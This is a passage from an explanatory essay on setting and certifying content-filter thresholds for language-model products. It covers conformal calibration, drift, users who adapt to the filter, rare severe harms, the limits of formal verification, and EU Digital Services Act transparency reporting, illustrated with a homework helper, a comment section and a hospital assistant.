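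These experiments used small language models, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, the result is credible partly because it is modest. An earlier version of the paper relied on single runs of hand-built streams, and when the authors re-examined that work, they found that a short window matched their method.

### Controlling the worst cases online

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* extends online control to CVaR, the mean loss in the worst cases. Its algorithm updates the filter's threshold and a second number, c, which estimates the loss at which the worst cases begin. The threshold follows the usual kind of update, but each loss L is first transformed as in Yeh and colleagues' method. Here CVaR covers the worst 15% of cases, so L becomes c + max(L − c, 0)/0.15.

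With c at 0.05, a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a response with a toxicity of 0.5 lowers the threshold by about 0.15, and a harmless response raises it by 0.0025. The excess over the target shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/T, so cutting it tenfold can take 100 times as many examples instead of ten times as many.

The researchers tested these settings on responses from Llama 3.2-3B, with one toxicity classifier as the filter and another in place of human raters. The mix of responses stayed the same in one stream, became steadily more toxic in another, and changed erratically in a third. The tail loss stayed close to its target in all three, though it fluctuated more in the changing streams.

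The comparison method kept one threshold, set on the first 1,000 samples. Its tail loss stayed well below the target throughout, but it blocked far more responses than necessary. The experiment therefore shows that online control can make a filter less restrictive, but not that it prevents harm that a fixed threshold would allow. The shift was easy for the filter to handle because the researchers created it by selecting responses that the filter itself scored as more toxic. They didn't test a rise in harm that the filter fails to recognize. Every response also got an immediate label.

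### Noticing drift

Some operators would rather keep a fixed threshold and recalibrate when a monitor detects a change. Priye and colleagues tested such a monitor in their concept-shift experiments on requests to a digital assistant. It labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, with a correction for the repeated tests. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time. If "probes" means all requests, the monitor had only about 100 labels by then, but if it means labelled requests, the system had already handled about 40,000 requests.

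Small shifts take a long time to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the error rate among automatic decisions rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 540 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Splitting that false-alarm chance across 80 tests raises the requirement to about 1,370 labels. If 5% of decisions are labelled, the system would make about 27,400 decisions, including about 685 extra errors, before collecting that many labels.

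Monitoring only the prompts takes fewer resources but is unreliable. Opoku and Banahene checked whether prompts unlike earlier ones were more likely to lead to violations. On general-knowledge questions, the 10% of prompts least like earlier ones had a violation rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the rest. In the toxicity test, their rate was 4.4 points lower than the rest. Opoku and Banahene conclude that their drift measure indicates how novel a prompt is and should not be used as an alarm.

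### When the filter itself changes

A new version of the filter can change every score even if the traffic stays the same. OpenAI warns that custom policies may need recalibration after upgrades, and this applies to any threshold set on its moderation scores. If an upgrade lowered the scores from the homework helper's filter, the filter might miss 140 of the 999 harmful calibration messages at the old threshold of 0.12, instead of 49.

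If the policy and the traffic are unchanged, the operator can fix this without new labels. It can run the stored messages through the new version and repeat the CRC calculation, which might set the threshold at 0.07. This requires keeping the text of the messages as well as their scores, which may be difficult for a children's product with strict privacy rules. The operator should also rescore a small fixed set of messages every day. If their scores change, the model has probably changed, even if no one announced it.

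An online update's long-run bound still holds through a model upgrade, because its derivation doesn't depend on which model produced the scores. But the update corrects the threshold only after misses, so rescoring first is safer.

Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, so its users must replace their filter entirely. Choosing a threshold at which the new filter blocks the same share of comments may not keep the miss rate the same, because the two filters may block different comments. In the earlier audit, the publisher's filter blocked 4,000 of 100,000 comments, of which 2,800 were harmful, and missed about 800 other harmful comments. If a new filter also blocked 4,000 but only half of them were harmful, its miss rate would be 44% instead of 22%. The publisher can set a new threshold by scoring its existing labelled comments with the new filter.

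Changes to the model behind Perspective scores also affect researchers who use the scores to measure toxicity. A chatbot tested this year may look less toxic than one tested last year only because the classifier changed. Rescoring the older chatbot's answers with the current version makes the comparison fair, if someone kept the answers. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore answers or exactly reproduce published results that depend on the scores.

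### People who adapt to the filter

Users respond to what a filter does. A nurse whose question is blocked rewords it, a reader whose comments keep disappearing leaves the site, and someone with bad intentions tries again. Later messages therefore depend on the threshold, but the calibration messages were collected before it was set, so the two sets of messages are no longer exchangeable. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a deployed model can change its users, their prompts and the people who evaluate it.

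A per-message guarantee also offers little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's guide suggests using moderation results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content, which addresses persistence more directly than a stricter threshold would.

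Recalibrating once after people adapt may not be enough, because they can adapt to the new threshold too. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calibrate repeatedly and prove that the risk stays controlled throughout. They tested the method on predicting credit defaults, where a lender's model can influence how applicants behave.

The online bound holds even against an adversary who knows the exact threshold before writing each message. As long as every label is correct and immediate, at most 56 of the first 1,000 harmful messages can get past the homework helper's filter. But the filter might meet the bound by blocking nearly everyone. If every harmful message scored close to zero, the threshold would stay near zero and the filter would block all messages about 95% of the time. The bound also limits only the fraction of harmful messages that get through, so an adversary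 who sends ten times as many can get roughly ten times as many through.

In practice, the operator sees only some of the labels. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses the case where the true label is visible only after certain decisions and an adversary may choose the data. Earlier methods for partial labels mostly assumed independent data from a stable source.

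An operator without a steady supply of labels could instead calibrate for a lower miss rate than it needs, to leave room for users to adapt. If adaptation changes the distribution of harmful messages by at most two percentage points in total variation distance, calibrating for a 3% miss rate keeps the expected rate within 5%. The two-point limit is hard to justify, because past traffic can't show how people will respond to a threshold they haven't encountered.

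## Whether guaranteed error bounds can replace one uniform filter

Keeping a local threshold valid takes labels, audits and repeated recalibration, while accepting the filter maker's default takes almost no work. The extra work is worthwhile only if a guaranteed local threshold achieves something that a uniform setting can't.

### The case for local thresholds

A uniform threshold strict enough for one product can block harmless requests in another. Suppose every customer of a filter had to use a threshold of 0.10, chosen for a homework helper, and 40% of nurses' harmless questions scored above it because they mention drugs and doses. A hospital assistant that receives 1,000 harmless questions a day would block 400 of them. With its own threshold of 0.6, it might block ten. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the filter.

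A guarantee also lets deployers set the error rate in terms they understand. A head teacher can judge whether letting through 5% of harmful messages is acceptable, but not whether the threshold should be 0.12 or "medium".

An auditor can test such a limit by labelling a fresh random sample, and can sometimes show that it was exceeded without one. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) use successful appeals to calculate a minimum for wrongful removals. If a platform removes D items and reverses R of those removals, and a share ε of the reversals didn't correct a real error, then the share of removals that were wrong is at least (1 − ε)R/D. If a platform promised at most 3% wrongful removals and reversed 47,000 out of a million, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

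Readers successfully appealed 30 of the publisher's 300 removals. If all 30 reversals were justified, at least 10% of removals were wrongful, which exceeds a 5% limit but is compatible with a 20% limit. A low count wouldn't show that the publisher met its limit, because readers may not appeal and the publisher may reject valid appeals. Still, there are many reversals to count. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

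### A flawed comparison of fixed and adaptive thresholds

*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive thresholds. Their system uses five detectors to decide whether to withhold a language model's answer. The fixed version set every detector's threshold at 0.6. The adaptive version started from a different threshold for most detectors, then adjusted for the domain, adding 0.15 for medicine and subtracting 0.10 for creative writing.

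The adaptive version did better on every measure. The miss rate fell from 20% to 2%, precision rose from 75% to 95%, and false alarms fell from 15 to 3. In medicine, the false alarm rate fell from 15% to 2%.

This is weak evidence for local thresholds. The paper doesn't report tuning the 0.6 baseline, so a better single threshold might have closed much of the gap. The two versions also started from different thresholds, so the results don't show how much the domain adjustments contributed. The reported rates imply that the test included only about 56 harmful prompts. The adjustments were set by hand, without a calibration set, so the experiment doesn't test statistical guarantees.

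The results are also hard to reconcile with the published rule, which withholds an answer when its safety score falls below the threshold. The medical setting raises that threshold from 0.6 to 0.95, so it should withhold more harmless answers, yet false alarms fell. The formula suggests that the score may actually rise with harm. The higher threshold would then explain the drop in false alarms, but it should also have let more harmful answers through. The other detectors might account for the difference, but Sharma and colleagues separately test only the one that catches repetitive answers.

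A fair experiment would tune one shared threshold and several local ones on the same labelled data, then compare them on new examples from each domain. The transfer tests by Sadhu and colleagues are better evidence that a shared threshold can fail. But local tuning can fail too, as it did for WildGuard on FlexBench.

### The case for a uniform setting

A uniform setting needs no local labels, but certifying a 1% miss rate for a particular deployment takes at least 299 labeled harmful examples. A small publisher that receives 2,000 comments a month, 0.5% of them harmful, would need two and a half years to collect that many, and its traffic would probably have changed by then.

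A uniform filter is also simpler to audit, because one large test covers the setting that every customer uses. If 1,000 deployers held separate certificates, each with a 5% failure probability, about 50 of the certificates could be false, and nobody would know which. However, the single test measures an average over customers, and the error rate for any one of them may be much higher.

The most serious argument for uniformity is that a careless deployer could set its miss budget at 30% and still truthfully advertise a statistically guaranteed filter. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform that declares a target risks missing it, so the rational choice is to declare an easy one. They suggest requiring the platform to publish the target it uses internally and explain every change. A platform could also keep its target but redefine the traffic it applies to, for example by leaving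 out a language the filter handles badly, so they suggest fixing and publishing that definition too.

A uniform setting prevents this only if deployers have to use it. Google's adjustable Gemini filters are off by default in recent models, so a careless developer can already deploy without them.

### A budget is a value judgement

Statistics can't determine whether α should be 5% or 1%. Suppose the homework helper receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 50 are harmful. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% would stop two more harmful messages a month on average. If it also raised the false alarm rate from 15% to 30%, the filter would block about 1,490 more harmless questions, or roughly 750 for each miss it prevented. Parents and teachers could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

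Defenders of the guarantee can reply that a uniform threshold involves the same judgement but hides the trade-off. The filter maker has already decided how many children's questions to block for each harmful message it stops. Publishing α and the false alarm rate lets other people challenge that choice. But the reply is convincing only if the people who suffer the errors have some say in how many are allowed.

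### Small rates and large numbers

At a miss rate of 1%, a filter misses 10,000 of every million harmful messages. A deployer that finds this unacceptable can set α from the number of misses it will accept. For 100 misses per million, α is 0.01%, and certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmful examples with no misses.

When the permitted miss rate α is small, the minimum sample at this confidence is about 3/α. To limit the expected misses among N harmful messages to M, the deployer therefore needs about 3N/M error-free examples. For a million harmful messages, a limit of 100 misses requires about 30,000 examples, and a limit of ten requires about 300,000. Misses also add up under a uniform filter, so the objection doesn't favor one. It does show that a very large service can't rely on a threshold alone and needs other defenses, such as suspending accounts that keep sending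 harmful messages.

### An average protects no particular user

If a child sends 20 harmful messages and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The operator can address this by defining the loss per child instead of per message, as 1 if any of the child's harmful messages gets through during a term and 0 otherwise. This loss never falls as the threshold rises, so CRC and the binomial bound both work, provided the calibration set is a random sample of children who send harmful messages.

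Certifying a 5% limit on this loss at 95% confidence requires data from at least 59 of these children, with no misses. If each child sent 20 messages and errors were independent, meeting the limit would require a miss rate of at most about 0.26% per message, so the filter would probably block many more harmless questions.

The result is still an average over children, so a child who writes in an unusual dialect may be much less protected. A school therefore has good reason not to tell parents that their own child has a 95% guarantee. A uniform filter provides no guarantee for an individual child either.

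### Rare catastrophic harm

Sampling can't certify protection against very rare, severe harm. To show at 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 messages, an operator needs about 300,000 random messages with no failures. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 2,500 hours, and a service that handles 100 million messages could still have up to about 1,000 failures.

The problem is worse if the limit applies to the miss rate for one severe category, such as requests for help building a biological weapon. The operator would then need 300,000 real requests of that kind, which it will never have. Testers can write artificial requests, but the certificate would cover only attacks like the ones they thought of.

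The best reply is to concede the point and protect against these harms in other ways, such as removing dangerous capabilities from the model or having a person approve certain actions. A uniform threshold doesn't guarantee safety from them either. But the filter maker sees attacks on all its customers, so it is better placed than any one hospital or publisher to choose a cautious threshold for severe categories.

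### What formal verification proves

A mathematical proof could in principle cover rare failures without sampling them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that three toxicity classifiers they had trained would block everything in a defined harmful region.

A classifier of this type first turns a text into a long list of numbers, x. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and drew a multidimensional box around the resulting lists. If coordinate i of the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the lowest total anywhere in the box is

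z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

The score rises with the total, so if the score at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. The proof is exact and quick to compute. It also covers points that an attacker chooses, which a sampling guarantee doesn't.

No box passed for any classifier at either of the two thresholds tested. When Kezins and colleagues split the examples into clusters with a smaller box around each, the proof still failed. Some points in a box may not correspond to any real text, so a failed proof doesn't prove that a harmful text can get through. But some of the original harmful texts scored as low as 0.002 to 0.07, well below the thresholds. The single box encloses those texts, so it could not have passed, and just running the examples through the classifier would have revealed the problem.

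A second method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the harmful examples and calculates what share of the mixture lies above the threshold. The table compares this share with the results of a test on 100 harmful texts, at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms.

| Classifier | Harmful texts caught in the test | Share of the fitted model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
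| BERT | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues call these shares probabilistic certificates, but the shares describe the fitted model, which the table suggests can differ greatly from real text. Counting how many of the 10,000 harmful texts each classifier blocked would have estimated its miss rate on similar texts to within one percentage point.

The proofs also cover only the last layer. They don't guarantee that the earlier layers will place a new harmful text inside the region, and an attacker may find wording that lands outside it. Nor do they cover harms missing from the 10,000 examples, such as encouragement of self-harm. Formal verification therefore can't yet provide the protection against rare harm that sampling lacks.

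### A common minimum with local thresholds

The two approaches can be combined. The filter maker sets a maximum threshold for a few severe categories, and a deployer may lower it but not raise it. For all other categories, the deployer calibrates its own threshold. The product blocks an item if either rule requires it. Deployers without enough labels to calibrate keep the filter maker's default.

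The severe categories have to be ones that every deployment would forbid, such as sexual material involving children and instructions for making weapons of mass destruction. Self-harm shouldn't be among them, because nurses need to discuss overdoses and children need to be able to ask for help. To prevent lax error limits, the filter maker's terms could also cap α, the allowed miss rate, for some products, for example at 5% in anything made for children.

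Adding the common minimum can't increase misses, so a local guarantee on misses still holds. But it can add false alarms, so the deployer must calibrate any limit on false alarms or wrongful removals with the minimum switched on.

The table shows how the three deployments might divide the work.

| | Homework helper | Comment section | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | 5% of harmful messages missed, for each topic | 20% of removals wrong | 1% of harmless questions blocked |
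| Who sets α | Schools and parents, with a child-safety specialist | The editor, who publishes it | The hospital's medication-safety committee |
| Who labels | Trained readers who know how children write | Moderators who can't see the filter's scores | Pharmacists |
| Certificate lasts | One term | One month | Six months |
| After it expires | Strict default setting | Moderators approve each removal | A pharmacist reviews blocked questions at once |

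Each certificate should also expire immediately if the filter, the policy or the group of users changes.

The homework helper has 101 harmful messages about self-harm. If its three topics share a 5% failure probability equally, the filter can't miss any of the 101, so the lowest score among them sets the threshold. With 119 messages, it could miss one. If the threshold blocks too many harmless messages about sadness, the operator can have a stronger model recheck the blocked messages, but the certificate must then include that model's errors.

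For the comment section, moderators check a random 200 removals each month, which takes about 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. The test passes if at most 30 were wrong. Each month's test has its own chance of a false pass, so if the true share of wrong removals stayed just above 20% all year, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 46%. The publisher shouldn't, therefore, present twelve monthly passes as a single 95% guarantee for the year.

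The hospital's pharmacists label 1,000 harmless questions. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 1% with 95% confidence allows at most four false alarms among them. If the common minimum already blocks three, perhaps questions about treating nerve-agent poisoning, the local threshold can block only one more. The hospital can't certify its miss rate. If it sees five attempts a year to divert opioids through the assistant, collecting even the 59 examples needed for a 5% limit would take almost 12 years. The hospital should say openly that it can't certify this rate, and rely on stock checks and controlled access to the drugs.

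### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online intermediaries, including services that host users' content. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these companies to report publicly on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

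The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, in separate rows for each moderation system, and to explain their choice of indicators. The largest platforms report every six months and must break the figures down by official EU language.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms' first reports in this format, which covered the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

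Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%, so its automated systems missed 48% of harmful content. For content other than ads, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. If YouTube's three figures describe the same content, about 1.1% of it was harmful, and a filter that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy.

Such figures are hard to interpret because the law doesn't define how to measure them. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy considers the information published under this provision so far essentially meaningless. Davy also argues that the DSA mostly requires counts of removals and appeals, which can't show how well moderation works. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal. The platform could then improve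 the figure by rejecting more appeals.

A certificate alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 15. Certifying with 95% confidence that at most 20% of removals are wrong limits the error at one threshold, while the template requires measured values for the whole reporting period. The certificate also doesn't bound recall.

The audits behind a certificate could supply those values. In the publisher's earlier audit of 100,000 comments, the filter correctly blocked an estimated 2,800, wrongly blocked 1,200 and missed 800. The publisher would report an accuracy of 98%, a precision of 70% and a recall of 78%. It could note in the template's context column that the 95% interval for recall runs from about 64% to 89%. These figures cover one month, so the publisher would need to repeat the audit through the year and combine the results.

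The publisher would have to report only if it counts as an intermediary for its readers' comments and is too large to be exempt. Article 15 almost certainly doesn't cover the hospital's internal assistant, and probably doesn't cover the homework helper, because neither mainly stores or transmits content for its users.

Article 15 doesn't require a company to set an error limit in advance, so a company can report a poor result without breaking any promise. Before the reporting period begins, the publisher could go further by announcing its 20% limit, which comments it covers and when it was set. Outsiders could then compare the limit with the audit results and the number of successful appeals.
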